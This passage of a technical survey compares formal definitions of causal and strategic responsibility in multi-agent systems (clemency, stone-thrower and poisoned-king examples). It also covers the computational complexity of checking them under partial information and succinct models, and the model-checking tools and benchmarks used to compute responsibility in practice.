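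*Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2017) uses a degree of responsibility that fits the modified definition. The degree is 1/k, where k is the smallest possible total of facts in the cause and variables held fixed. In one example, a plan needs two tasks and nobody performs either. This has the same structure as the clemency case, and each failure again has degree 1/2. Computing the degree is Sigma-2-complete for causal models in general, NP-complete if the equations contain no negation, and possible in polynomial time if they contain only "and", as the prisoner's equation does.

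**Share of power.** Saving the prisoner takes both agents, so for the Shapley value the pair scores 1 and every smaller coalition scores 0. Whoever joins second raises the score from 0 to 1, so each has a share of 1/2. Mu and Najib instead score a coalition by how likely the prisoner is to die if its members refuse and everyone else tries to save the prisoner. One refusal is enough to kill the prisoner, so the empty coalition scores 0 and all others score 1. Now whoever joins first raises the score, but each share is still ½ (1 − 0) + ½ (1 − 1) = 1/2.

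**Protocol violation.** Suppose a rule required the board and the governor to support requests from innocent prisoners. If only the board had broken it, the prisoner would still have died, so the board's deviation was sufficient. The governor's was too, so the verdict is {{board}, {governor}}. If the rules left both free to refuse, nobody deviated, and the verdict is {∅}, which includes no agent.

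| Definition | Who is responsible | Kind of computation |
|---|---|---|
| Power to prevent | the pair, neither alone | search for a joint move that works against every reply (polynomial time for a given coalition) |
| Seeing to it | each | check every world that the actual choice leaves open (polynomial time) |
| Actual cause, modified | the pair, each as a part | search for facts to change and facts to hold fixed (D^P-complete) |
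| Actual cause, original | each, with degree 1/2 | find the smallest change that makes a refusal decisive (logarithmically many NP queries for two-valued variables) |
| Shapley value | each, with a share of 1/2 | count the coalitions in which a member makes the difference (#P-complete for transition systems) |
| Protocol violation | each separately, if refusing broke a rule | compare the run with others in which fewer parties deviate (undecidable for unlimited sessions) |

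### When the board decides first

In practice, the board decides first, and the request reaches the governor only if the board supports it. Shi (2023), in *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games*, analyses this procedure as a game tree. If the board refuses, neither party ever had the power to prevent the outcome, because the board could not rely on the governor to agree and the governor never had a move.

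It is less clear who saw to the outcome, because logicians have extended this idea to several moves in different ways. Under one definition, an agent sees to an outcome if their plan guaranteed it. A governor who intended to refuse would then be responsible without having done anything, which Shi compares to punishing a thoughtcrime. Under another, an agent sees to an outcome by removing the last chance of a different one. A doctor who leaves a dying patient untreated for six days and provides a certain cure on the seventh would then have seen to the recovery, but hardly deserves credit for guaranteeing it, since the patient could have died during the wait.

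Shi therefore combines the two ideas. An agent is responsible for seeing to an outcome if it could guarantee the outcome from the start, kept that ability throughout, and removed the last chance of any other outcome. The board meets all three conditions when it refuses. The governor does not, because the board had already removed the last chance. The order of the decisions therefore matters, because both parties saw to the death when they refused at the same time, but only the board did when it refused first.

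In games with a single round of simultaneous choices, the power to prevent an outcome can be defined in terms of seeing to it. If S_a φ means that agent a is responsible for seeing to φ, then a could have prevented φ exactly when φ ∧ S_a ¬S_a ¬φ is true. In other words, φ happened, and a saw to it that a did not see to ¬φ. Shi proves that neither notion can be defined in terms of the other in games with several moves, so a logic for these games needs both. An algorithm can still evaluate any formula that combines them in time proportional to the formula's length times the number of nodes in the game tree.

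### The two stone-throwers

Suzy and Billy each throw a stone at a bottle. Suzy's stone arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it if hers had not, so neither throw passes the but-for test.

A simple causal model has a variable for each throw, and the bottle shatters if either person throws. This is the structure of the clemency case, so Suzy and Billy come out equal. Halpern adds variables for whether each stone hits:

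Suzy hits = Suzy throws

Billy hits = Billy throws ∧ ¬(Suzy hits)

bottle shatters = Suzy hits ∨ Billy hits

In the actual event, "Billy hits" is 0. If we hold it at 0 and stop Suzy from throwing, the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause under the modified definition. If we stop Billy from throwing, Suzy's stone still hits, and holding other variables at their actual values cannot change that, so Billy's throw is not even part of a cause. Halpern takes this approach because people who argue that Suzy broke the bottle point out that her stone hit it and Billy's did not.

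Chockler and Halpern therefore give Suzy a degree of responsibility of 1 and Billy 0. But the test uses a situation in which Billy throws alone and misses, although his aim is perfect. If the modeller rules out this situation as unreasonable, the test has to use one in which Billy doesn't throw, and Suzy's degree falls to 1/2. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) likewise gives Billy degree 0 and makes Suzy's depend on which situations the modeller allows.

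In *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, Baier, Funke and Majumdar prove that their causal backward responsibility matches the but-for test exactly, so only the pair of throwers is responsible and each has a share of 1/2. They object to holding "Billy hits" fixed because Billy's miss followed from the throws and was not anyone's decision, and they want responsibility to depend only on agents' choices. They give the example of two assassins who shoot the same person simultaneously, neither knowing about the other. They argue that we would hold both responsible, even though physics may determine whose bullet arrives first.

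The assassins example is a better argument for equal guilt than for equal causation, because one can believe that only one bullet killed the victim and still blame both shooters equally. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame allows this because it depends on what each agent believed. In one of their examples, Suzy thinks four situations are equally likely: the bottle is already broken, both stones will hit together, hers will hit first, or Billy will not throw. Her degrees of responsibility are 0, 1/2, 1 and 1, so her degree of blame is their average, 5/8. Similarly, if each assassin knew about the other and thought either bullet equally likely to arrive first, each would have degree of blame 1/2, whichever bullet killed the victim.

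The same dispute arises over clemency when the board refuses first and the governor would have refused too. If the model has a variable for whether a refusal by the governor took effect, holding it at 0 makes the board's refusal the only cause. Under the but-for test, only the board and the governor together are responsible.

### What the disagreements turn on

**Necessary or sufficient contribution.** In *Sufficient and necessary causation are dual*, Künnemann (2017) proves that one can compute all the sufficient causes of an event from its necessary causes, and vice versa. A set of facts is sufficient exactly if no change to the facts outside it could have prevented the outcome. Saving the prisoner would have required changing both refusals, so each refusal is sufficient on its own. The conversion can be slow for large sets of causes, but it requires no new evidence. People who disagree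 about whether to blame the pair or each party may therefore agree about everything that happened.

They need to decide what the verdict is for. Necessary causes are useful for redesigning the procedure because they show what would have had to change to avoid the outcome. Sufficient causes show whose conduct was enough to bring it about, which is useful for deterring misconduct. They also distinguish harm that people could only do together from harm that each could have done alone, as *Causality & Control Flow* (2019) points out.

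The definitions differ in whether they hold fixed what the other agents did, hold fixed their plans, or let them do anything. In the earlier example, the assassin planned to add poison only if the bodyguard added an antidote. If the poisoning is held fixed, the antidote saved the victim. If the assassin's plan is held fixed, the bodyguard made no difference, because without the antidote there would have been no poison. If the assassin may do anything, the bodyguard could not have guaranteed the victim's death by leaving the antidote out, and so is not responsible for the survival.

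Once we choose to hold plans fixed, evidence about those plans can settle who was responsible. Baier, Funke and Majumdar describe three accident victims and four bystanders who arrive one after another, each able to help one victim. Only the first helps. If the other three would have refused whatever anyone else did, each of those three has a causal share of 1/3. But if the fourth would have helped after seeing the third help, the third has a share of 2/3 and the second and fourth have 1/6 each. In the clemency example, the relevant evidence would show what the governor would have done if the board had supported the request. Such evidence may exist, because the governor had publicly supported clemency in the Montana case on which Shi based the example.

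What the board believed about the governor is also a question of fact. If it thought the governor would agree with probability p, its degree of blame is p × 1 + (1 − p) × ½ = (1 + p)/2. The more the board expected the governor to agree, the more it is to blame for refusing. But no evidence can determine whether to judge the board by what it believed, by what the governor would have done, or by what it could have guaranteed.

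**Individual or coalition.** If the board and the governor could have consulted each other, which is a matter of fact, it is more reasonable to hold the pair responsible for failing to act together. If they could not, the facts do not settle whether a pair that never acted as a group can bear responsibility. A court that can punish only individuals may have to use a definition that assigns responsibility to individuals. A legislature could also give both decisions to one office, which could then save the prisoner by itself. Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, show that merging agents in this way can make someone individually responsible where nobody was before.

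Some definitions treat responsibility as yes-or-no, while others grade it. Suppose eight more officials could each have blocked clemency, and all ten refused. The board's Shapley share and its degree of responsibility under the original definition both fall from 1/2 to 1/10, although the board acted exactly as before. Under the seeing-to-it definition, the board is still responsible without qualification. Shares that add up to 1 are convenient for dividing the cost of compensation, but they suit deterrence less well, since every refusal was enough to cause the prisoner's death.

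## How partial knowledge and compact models raise the cost

If responsibility is defined as the power to prevent an outcome, an algorithm can check in polynomial time whether a given coalition is responsible. This bound assumes that the model lists every state separately and the result of every combination of moves, and that every agent can see the whole state. Large systems seldom meet all of these conditions, and dropping them makes the check harder.

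### When the number of agents grows

The transition table for n factories has 2ⁿ entries for a single state. The standard ATL algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of the table, so it takes time exponential in n.

Laroussinie and colleagues therefore also study tables written as formulas. For each state, the modeller lists pairs of a formula about the agents' moves and a next state. The first true formula determines where the system goes. For the river with three factories, where A, B and C mean that the factory pollutes, two pairs are enough:

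(A ∨ (B ∧ C), fish dead), (true, fish alive)

The input is now short, but a single step of the algorithm becomes hard because it has to decide whether the coalition has a joint move that leads to a safe state whatever moves the others make. This problem is Sigma-2-complete, and the hardness proof needs only three states. Given a formula ∃X ∀Y φ, the proof uses one agent for each variable. The first state leads to a good state if the agents' moves make φ true and to a bad state otherwise, so the agents for X can guarantee the good state exactly if the formula is true.

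Checking a whole ATL formula takes polynomially many such steps. Laroussinie and colleagues prove that this problem is complete for Delta-3, the class of problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can decide with a Sigma-2 oracle. Wojciech Jamroga and Jürgen Dix had earlier placed it in Sigma-2, but their algorithm handled negation incorrectly. If a coalition cannot guarantee an outcome, that does not mean its opponents can guarantee the opposite. For example, when two players each pick a side of a coin, neither player can guarantee a match or guarantee a mismatch. Negation matters for responsibility because minimality requires that smaller coalitions do not have the power.

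Complexity also depends on how the model encodes moves. In an alternating transition system, an older kind of model, each move is a set of next states that the agent allows, and the sets chosen by all the agents always have exactly one state in common. The algorithm can therefore find which states remain possible by intersecting the coalition's sets, without trying every reply from the other agents. Checking a single step is then NP-complete, and checking an ATL formula is Delta-2-complete.

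Sometimes the table can stay small because the agents are interchangeable. Pedersen, Dyrkolbotn and colleagues (2013), in *Concurrent Game Structures with Roles*, describe a network of n sensors that raises an alarm if at least k of them detect something. There are 2ⁿ combinations of signals, but only the number of signalling sensors matters, and it has n + 1 possible values. Pedersen and colleagues give each agent a role and record only how many agents in each role choose each action. For a role with n agents and a actions, the number of entries is

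(n + a − 1)! / (n! (a − 1)!).

If a model records only how many agents in each role choose each action, a secret ballot between two candidates with 101 voters needs 102 entries instead of about 2.5 × 10³⁰. Model checking is polynomial in the size of these smaller models, which grow exponentially with the number of roles instead of the number of agents. This helps with voters, who share a role, but not with factories that all hold different amounts of pollutant, because each factory needs its own role.

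### Uniform strategies

An agent may have an action that would prevent an outcome without knowing which action it is. *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks* (Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent who knows that some password opens a safe but doesn't know which one. A model of the safe has one state for each password that might be correct. An ordinary strategy can enter the right password in each state, so under the usual reading of ATL the agent can open the safe.

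To exclude such strategies, the model needs a relation ~ₐ for each agent a, where q ~ₐ q′ means that a cannot tell the states q and q′ apart. A strategy f for agent a is uniform if

q ~ₐ q′ implies f(q) = f(q′).

The agent must also have the same actions available in both states, since otherwise it could tell the states apart by its options. In the model of the safe, an agent following a uniform strategy enters the same password in every state.

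Yazdanpanah and colleagues use uniform strategies to define responsibility for an outcome at the end of a known history. A coalition is responsible if, at some earlier state on the history, it had a uniform strategy that would have avoided the outcome, and no smaller coalition inside it ever had one.

In one example, four community leaders visit a king. N and E carry pills with 1 and 3 grams of poison. W and S carry pills with 3 and 5 grams of an antidote that is itself poisonous. Each gram of antidote cancels a gram of poison, and 4 leftover grams of either are lethal. N and E decide first whether to drop their pills into the king's wine. W and S then decide without knowing what is in the wine. All four drop their pills, which leaves 4 grams of antidote, and the king dies.

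None of the four could have guaranteed the king's survival alone. The responsible coalitions are {N, S}, {E, S}, {W, S} and {N, E, W}. For example, W and S could have arranged for only W to drop a pill, which would have kept the king alive whatever N and E did. The Shapley value gives S a share of 1/2 and each of the others 1/6.

### Objective and subjective ability

A uniform strategy prescribes the same action in all the states that an agent cannot tell apart, but it may not succeed in all of them. A coalition has objective ability if some uniform strategy succeeds from the actual state. It has subjective ability if some uniform strategy succeeds from every state that any of its members considers possible. Suppose an agent does not know that the password to a safe is 4711. Entering 4711 in every state is a uniform strategy that works from the actual state, so the agent is objectively able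 to open the safe. It is not subjectively able to, because it could only find the password by luck.

Yazdanpanah and colleagues use objective ability, which can produce harsh verdicts. In a variant of the story, N holds back and the other three drop their pills. The cup then contains 3 grams of poison and 8 of antidote, and the king dies from the 5 grams of surplus antidote. Either W or S could have saved him by holding back, whatever the other did, so each is individually responsible. But neither knew that the cup contained 3 grams of poison. If it had contained none, the king could have died even if W held back, because S's pill alone is deadly. If it had contained 4 grams, he could have died even if S held back, because W might have held back too. In the subjective sense, each had the power to save him only as part of a larger coalition, such as W and S together.

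The two versions of the definition also give different results in the changed story. Yazdanpanah and colleagues' formal definition compares coalitions over the whole history, so {W, S} is not minimal, because W alone had the power once the cup contained 3 grams. Their ATL translation compares coalitions at one state at a time. Before anyone acted, W and S had the power together but neither had it alone, so {W, S} counts as responsible under the translation.

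Gladyshev and colleagues use a subjective notion. Leaving aside minimality, a group G is responsible for φ if

φ ∧ Y ∃δ_G E_G [δ_G] ¬φ.

Here Y refers to the previous step, E_G means that everyone in G knows that the formula after it is true, and [δ_G] ¬φ means that φ is false after G takes the joint action δ_G. The definition also extends to risk. For example, a medical system can choose among treatments with a 55%, 30% or 10% risk of death. None guarantees survival, so the system cannot be responsible for a death in the usual sense. But if it knows the probabilities and doesn't choose the safest treatment, it is responsible for the unnecessary risk, even if the patient lives.

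Model checking in this logic takes time proportional to the size of the model times the length of the formula, as in ordinary ATL. However, "∃δ_G" abbreviates a list of all of G's joint actions, and minimality requires a list of all smaller groups. Both lists can grow exponentially with the number of agents, so the formula's length and the running time can too.

### Why memory matters

With full information, an algorithm can choose the coalition's move in each state separately. A uniform strategy must use the same move in indistinguishable states, but the moves that work in those states may differ, so the algorithm has to consider whole strategies. If strategies are memoryless, each one is a table with one action per observation and is no larger than the model. An algorithm can check a guessed table by deleting the coalition's moves that are not in it and testing whether the remaining system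 can reach a bad state. Deciding whether a coalition can avoid a set of bad states is therefore in NP.

ATL formulas may contain other formulas about ability, some of them negated. The algorithm evaluates the innermost ones first and queries an NP oracle for each state. ATL model checking with uniform memoryless strategies is therefore in Delta-2, and it is also complete for that class.

Yazdanpanah and colleagues prove that checking responsibility is also Delta-2-complete. For a coalition Γ and a history with k earlier states, their algorithm makes 1 + k(1 + |Γ|) ATL checks. One check confirms that the outcome occurred. The others test the coalition, and each coalition formed by removing one member, at every earlier state.

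The lower-bound proof starts with a model and an ATL formula Φ from the known hardness proof for ATL. It adds a new first state, where Φ is false and a new agent i can either wait or let the original system start. Suppose i lets it start. If Φ is true in the original initial state, then i is responsible for it, since i could have kept Φ false by waiting forever. If Φ is false there, the outcome has not occurred, so nobody is responsible. Deciding whether i is responsible is therefore at least as hard as checking Φ.

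Restricting agents to memoryless strategies can make it too easy to excuse them. Suppose the safe shows the same prompt after every failed attempt. A memoryless agent has to enter the same password each time, while an agent with memory is sure to open the safe by trying every password.

ATL model checking with partial information becomes undecidable under perfect recall, where a strategy may depend on everything the agent has seen. Researchers had long cited this result before Cătălin Dima and Ferucio Țiplea published a formal proof in 2011. Histories have no maximum length, so a strategy is no longer a finite table. An algorithm can still handle a single agent by tracking the set of states the agent considers possible, because there are only finitely many such sets. Two agents who see different things must also consider what the other may have seen, what the other thinks they have seen,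 and so on, which no finite summary can capture in general. Dima and Țiplea use this difficulty to encode a Turing machine's computation in a coalition's strategy, so that the coalition can succeed exactly if the machine never halts. An algorithm for this model checking problem would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

This is consistent with Baier, Funke and Majumdar's polynomial bound for game trees with perfect recall, because their trees are finite and the members of a coalition share what they know. In a transition system, a modeller can give an agent limited memory by storing it in the state, for instance as a counter of failed attempts that the agent can see, but each stored bit can double the number of states.

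### Models that do not list their states

Forty switches that can each be open or closed have 2⁴⁰ joint positions, about a trillion. Users of model checkers don't list these states. They write a short program whose variables describe them. He, Mittelmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems*, study models of this kind. The states are the possible values of a set of Boolean variables, some private to one agent and others belonging to the environment. Each agent sees its own variables and some of the environment's. Formulas define the initial states, the legal actions and the transitions. The rule for the fish in the two-factory example could be

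dead′ ↔ dead ∨ (pollute_A ∧ pollute_B),

where the prime marks the value in the next state. Laroussinie and colleagues' formulas shorten only the transition table, while these also replace the list of states.

ATL model checking is EXP-complete for succinct models even when agents have full information, so it is provably outside P. He et al. give the following bounds for agents with partial information and memoryless strategies. Every problem in the two succinct columns is complete for the class shown.

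| Logic | Explicit, objective | Explicit, subjective | Succinct, objective | Succinct, subjective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition logic (one step) | P | NP-hard, in Delta-2 | PSPACE | P^NEXP |
| ATL | Delta-2 | Delta-2 | P^NEXP | P^NEXP |
| ATL* | PSPACE | PSPACE | P^NEXP | P^NEXP |
| Strategy logic with knowledge | PSPACE | PSPACE | AEXP(poly) | AEXP(poly) |

P^NEXP, the exponential counterpart of Delta-2, is the class of problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can decide with a NEXP oracle. He and colleagues show that ATL is in this class by giving an algorithm that first writes out the explicit model, which takes exponential time. The algorithm then works through the formula from the inside out. For each subformula about ability, it queries an NP oracle about all the states at once. The number of rounds is at most proportional to the length of the formula, although each round may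 contain exponentially many queries. Enrico Malizia showed that algorithms of this kind can decide exactly the problems in P^NEXP.

ATL* is harder than ATL for explicit models but not for succinct ones. Checking its conditions on runs takes time exponential in the length of the formula, but the algorithm for succinct models already takes exponential time, so the total remains exponential. He and colleagues suggest that the difference for explicit models may help explain why the model checker MCMAS supports ATL but not ATL*.

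The lower-bound proof uses a problem about formulas with free variables x₁ to x_w. A solution is an assignment to these variables for which some Boolean functions make a condition true for all values of certain other variables. The problem is to decide whether x_w is 1 in the solution that is largest when read as a binary number. One can find this solution by fixing the variables in order, each time asking whether the next one can be 1 given the values so far. Each question is in NEXP, because the table of a Boolean function is exponentially long in the number of its arguments.

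He and colleagues turn this search into a game with one stage per variable:

1. At stage i, the coalition claims values for the earlier variables and tries to show that xᵢ can be 1.
2. A challenger either tests this or disputes the claim about an earlier variable xⱼ.
3. If the coalition claimed that xⱼ is 1, it has to defend this at stage j. If it claimed that xⱼ is 0, the ATL formula requires that the coalition could not have won at stage j.

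Some members of the coalition play the unknown functions. Each sees only the stage of the game and its function's arguments, so its uniform strategy at each stage is the function's table. A short description of what an agent can see therefore leads to an exponentially long strategy.

One-step ability in the objective sense avoids this problem. Only the joint move in the actual state matters, and any legal move there can be part of a uniform strategy, so partial information doesn't make the property harder to check. In the subjective sense, a plan must also succeed in the other states that the group's members consider possible. In those states, other members may see different things and choose different actions. There can be exponentially many such cases, so even a one-step plan can be exponentially long.

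These results correct *The Complexity of Model Checking Succinct Multiagent Systems*, in which Huang, Chen and Su classified succinct ATL and ATL* with partial information as NEXP-complete in 2015. Both halves of the proof contain errors, which He and colleagues found. The hardness proof used a formula about a single step, for which the problem is only PSPACE-complete. The upper bound relied on an exponential-time computation that switches polynomially many times between "there is" and "for all", which may be more powerful than NEXP. Huang and colleagues also used separate operators for choosing a strategy and for describing the resulting runs, but the corrected bound is P^NEXP for their version too.

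Computations with this kind of switching define the class AEXP(poly), which contains P^NEXP. Formulas of strategy logic can name strategies and quantify over them, as in "there is a strategy x for A such that for every strategy y for B …". AEXP(poly) is the right class for this logic because each strategy is an exponentially long table and the number of switches is at most proportional to the length of the formula. Unlike ATL, strategy logic can express that an agent could have avoided an outcome by changing its own strategy while the others kept theirs.

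### Which bounds apply to responsibility

Some of the results that He and colleagues prove about ability carry over directly to responsibility. Yazdanpanah and colleagues' algorithm makes polynomially many ATL checks, so checking responsibility in a succinct model is in P^NEXP. Their hardness proof still works, because one extra state and one extra agent add little to the length of the description. If the outcome can be any ATL formula, checking objective responsibility in a succinct model is therefore P^NEXP-complete. The same argument shows that the problem is Delta-3-complete for agents with full information when formulas replace the transition table.

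These lower bounds do not apply if the outcome is a plain fact, such as the king's death, because the hardness proofs rely on outcomes that describe nested abilities. For an explicit model, the problem then combines an NP condition, that the coalition had a suitable strategy, with a coNP condition, that no smaller coalition ever had one. It is therefore in D^P and cannot be Delta-2-complete unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. For succinct models, the two conditions are in NEXP and coNEXP. Bulling and Dastani's one-step definition is easier still to check. With full information, it combines a Sigma-2 and a Pi-2 condition even in a succinct model, so it is in D₂^P. Matching lower bounds for these cases would need separate proofs.

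Checking minimality takes more care under subjective ability, because a coalition can lose power by gaining a member. Its strategy must then also succeed in the states that the new member considers possible. Removing one member at a time is no longer a valid test, since a much smaller coalition may have the power even if every coalition between the two lacks it. The upper bounds of Delta-2 and P^NEXP still hold, because the oracle can guess the smaller coalition along with its strategy. Pooling the members' knowledge would avoid the problem, but Gladyshev and colleagues consider pooled knowledge too weak a basis for blame, so they require each member to know that the strategy would work.

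Shares of responsibility would also need new proofs. Under partial information, confirming a switching pair means finding a strategy that works with the agent and showing that every strategy fails without the agent. For explicit models with memoryless strategies, whether an agent has a positive Shapley share is then a Sigma-2 condition, whereas with full information the corresponding problem is in NP.

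All these bounds assume that the judge knows exactly what happened. Yazdanpanah and colleagues suggest two ways to judge when several histories fit the evidence. A cautious judge, as in a murder trial, would hold a coalition responsible only if it is responsible in every possible history. A credulous judge would need only one history in which it is responsible, as when a doctor treats a patient for every virus that might have caused an illness. The number of possible histories can grow exponentially with their length. Yazdanpanah and colleagues leave analyzing both kinds of judge to future work.

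## How large a system can be checked in practice

Worst-case bounds do not determine how large a model a program can handle in practice. Computer scientists have been building model checkers for multi-agent systems for more than 20 years. Most of these programs check what coalitions can do, so a user who wants to know who is responsible has to ask several questions about ability. A group at the Dresden University of Technology has built a tool that computes shares of responsibility directly.

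### Model checkers for strategic ability

| Tool | Model the user supplies | What the tool checks |
|---|---|---|
| MCMAS | a description of each agent in a language called ISPL | ATL |
| MCMAS for strategy logic | the same, in an extended version | strategy logic, or a simpler form of it with one goal at a time |
| STV | one small automaton per agent | whether a coalition with partial information has a memoryless strategy |
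| VITAMIN | a concurrent game structure or a similar model | several logics, including ATL |
| PRISM-games | a game with chance moves | how probable a coalition can make an outcome |
| ATL\*AS | ISPL, with final states if runs can end | ATL*, for finite or infinite runs |

Ferrando and Malvone (2024) describe MCMAS as one of the most widely used of these tools but criticise it for being hard to install and extend. Their own tool, VITAMIN, keeps models, logics and checking methods in separate modules. Experts can upload files, while other users answer questions about how many agents there are, what each can do in each state and where the actions lead. VITAMIN then draws the model, and the user enters a formula. Ferrando and Malvone report no running times because they consider benchmarks outside the scope of a paper on design.

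STV is for agents with partial information. It stores every state separately, but it can first shrink the model by partial-order reduction. When agents act independently, many orders of the same actions lead to the same result, and the tool keeps only some of them. Even so, *STV+Reductions* (Kurpiewski, Pazderski and colleagues, 2021) reported that the number of states limited verification to toy models of voting systems. *STV+AGR* (Kurpiewski, Mikulski and Jamroga, 2022) added a method that checks each part of a system separately, using assumptions about how the other parts behave.

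### Turning responsibility into queries

To find out whether factories A and B are forward responsible for the death of the fish in the river with three factories, a user enters the model and three formulas:

| Query | Answer | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨A, B⟩⟩ G ¬dead | true | A and B can save the fish together. |
| ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ G ¬dead | false | A cannot save them alone. |
| ⟨⟨B⟩⟩ G ¬dead | false | B cannot save them alone. |

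The pair is therefore responsible. If agents have full information, checking a coalition of k members takes at most k + 1 queries, because it is enough to remove one member at a time. STV, however, checks subjective ability, which a coalition can lose by gaining a member, so the user has to query every smaller coalition within it too, for a total of 2ᵏ queries.

Finding all the responsible coalitions among n agents can take 2ⁿ queries. With 20 agents, that is about a million queries, which would take about 12 days at one second each. With full information, the user can skip any coalition that contains a smaller one with the same power. For a run that has already gone wrong, the user also has to encode the run in the model, with a separate version of the model for each coalition.

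If chance plays a part, the answer to each query is a probability. To compute one agent's share, the algorithm by Mu and Najib needs two such queries for each coalition of the other agents. That makes 2ⁿ queries for n agents, so four for the two cars in the snow and 1,024 for ten cars.

### How long a single query takes

*ATL\*AS* (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025) reports the time taken by individual queries. The tool translates the condition in a query into an automaton, a machine that reads a run state by state and tracks progress towards the condition. It then combines the automaton with the model to form a game. If runs end, the coalition has to avoid every final state in which the condition is unmet, and the algorithm removes losing states step by step, as in the train game. If runs go on forever, the game is a parity game.

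One version of the program lists every state of this game. The symbolic version stores sets of states as binary decision diagrams, compact graphs that represent Boolean functions, and can process a whole set in one operation.

In the first test, two agents could each increase a shared counter or wait, and the query was whether one of them could make the counter reach its maximum. On a desktop computer, the version that lists states took over 27 hours to check a system with nearly 500,000 states, while the symbolic version checked one with more than 3 million in under an hour and a half.

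Long formulas were a more serious obstacle than large models. On a model with about 1,000 states, the running time grew steadily up to 11 nested conditions and exponentially after that. With 19 or more conditions, the programs that build the automaton ran out of resources. This matters little for an outcome such as dead fish, whose formula has a single temporal operator, but it limits questions about long sequences of events.

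Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli also compared their tool with the one-goal strategy-logic version of MCMAS. In this test, several processes compete for a shared resource, and the tools check whether each process can ensure it never waits forever.

| Processes | States | ATL\*AS | MCMAS, one-goal strategy logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 0.94 s | 0.15 s |
| 3 | 21 | 1.63 s | 3.96 s |
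| 4 | 49 | 3.17 s | 234 s |
| 5 | 113 | 6.85 s | 4,339 s |
| 6 | 257 | 21.40 s | 60,851 s |

MCMAS needed almost 17 hours for a model with 257 states. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli attribute their tool's greater speed to smaller automata, a newer algorithm for parity games and a simpler logic. Their tool is also much faster on finite runs than on infinite ones, often by several orders of magnitude, so it is worth using finite runs to model a system that has a definite end.

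Their most realistic model has an attacker, five servers and two defenders who share a budget. Queries about what the attacker could achieve took less than an hour, even on models with over a million states. Another query tested whether the defenders could ensure that a given server was no longer compromised after ten steps. The smallest sufficient budget was between 10 and 14, depending on the rule the defenders used to turn warning signs into suspicion. A verdict about responsibility would require this query and two more, to show whether either defender could have protected the server alone.

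Real defenders would see only part of what the attacker does. Model checking ATL* is undecidable for agents with partial information and perfect recall, so the model gives the defenders full information but forbids responses that their observations would not justify. The result depends on how well these restrictions reproduce the defenders' ignorance.

### Letting a language model propose the strategy

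Some researchers restrict strategies to short lists of rules, such as "if a train is waiting, open the gate; otherwise keep it closed", and limit the total length of the conditions to a number k. Checking any one list is comparatively easy, but the number of possible lists grows exponentially with k.

*A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (Aruta, Malvone and colleagues, 2026) avoids searching through all the lists. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, receives the game and the goal and proposes a list of rules for each member of the coalition. The method accepts the proposed strategy only if VITAMIN confirms that it works. Otherwise, the language model can receive an explanation and try again.

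Aruta and colleagues built 4,211 test problems and report results for 1,411, of which 92% were correct. In 41 cases the language model proposed a strategy that failed, and in 72 it found none although the goal seemed achievable. The language-model method took about 200 seconds on a game with 50 states, a coalition of 11 agents and k = 100. NatSTV, an exhaustive search tool, took about 312 seconds with 12 states, three agents and k = 10, and timed out with 14 states. NatSTV was much faster on the smallest games, taking less than a second with six states, while the language-model method took over a minute. The comparison is only rough, because the two tools used different values of k even for games of the same size.

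Judging responsibility also requires showing when no strategy exists, and the method is weaker at this. The language model's failure to find a strategy for factory A alone does not prove that A has none. Aruta and colleagues use an ordinary ATL check to rule out strategies of any length, which would be enough for the three factories. But if A could save the fish only by following a very long list of rules, the ATL check would be positive, and only an exhaustive search could settle whether A had a strategy within the limit k.

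### The Dresden tool

The tool by Baier and colleagues computes Shapley shares in four steps:

1. It builds a transition system from a program in the language of the model checker PRISM. The program must not contain probabilities.
2. It sets aside states that cannot have any responsibility. These include states with only one outgoing arrow and states where control no longer matters, because the good side wins even if it controls nothing or loses even if it controls everything.
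3. If the user wants, it combines the remaining states into groups and treats each group as one player.
4. It computes the players' shares, either by trying every coalition or by first finding out which players have any responsibility at all.

Trying every coalition works for up to about 30 players, which form more than a billion coalitions. Larger models need grouping, sampling or the refinement algorithm.

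### Grouping and sampling

*Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems* describes three ways to form groups automatically. The most obvious is to treat each module of the program, such as a sender or a receiver, as a player. But when several modules can move in the same state, the state does not belong to any one of them, so the tool adds a scheduler that first chooses which module will move. The state after this choice belongs to the chosen module. The scheduler and each action that several modules perform together are also players.

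Users can instead group states by the value of a variable, for example by the point the program has reached in its code. To group by action, the tool splits each state into a series of small decisions about which actions to make available. All the decisions about one action then belong to the same player.

In a protocol that resends lost messages, grouping states by the sender's position assigned 2/3 of the responsibility to the position where the sender waits for a reply. This was puzzling because the sender has no choices there. A second analysis grouped states by the positions of both the sender and the channel, and it placed the responsibility at the start of transmission in the channel. The channel could lose messages at that point, and did so in the failing run.

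Grouping by module is sensitive to small changes in the program. In the dining philosophers, a standard example, philosophers at a round table compete for shared forks. At first the scheduler had all the responsibility, because its choice of an action such as "philosopher 1 takes fork 2" left the philosopher nothing to decide. When the program was changed so that each philosopher chose a fork before taking it, the scheduler's share fell to 1/2. A similar change to a model with three generals reduced the scheduler's share from 1 to 0.08. An engineer who finds that the scheduler is responsible for everything should therefore first check whether the model puts the choices in the right place.

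Even large models can be checked if there are few groups, because the running time grows exponentially with the number of groups but only linearly with the number of states. The tests in *Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems* confirmed the linear growth for up to 500,000 states and seven groups.

The tool can also estimate shares from randomly chosen coalitions. The precision of the estimate depends on the sample size, not on the number of players. If one draws 10,000 random joining orders and counts how often a player makes the difference, the standard error is at most 0.005. But a sample of this size would almost certainly miss a player with a share of one in a million, so sampling cannot show that a share is zero.

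### Splitting blocks only where needed

In many large models, only a few states have any responsibility. The refinement algorithm finds them by treating whole blocks of states as players and splitting the blocks as needed:

1. It puts all the states into one block, or into a few random blocks.
2. It finds the blocks that make the difference to some coalition of other blocks.
3. If each of these blocks contains only one state, it stops.
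4. Otherwise, it splits at least one of the larger ones and returns to step 2.

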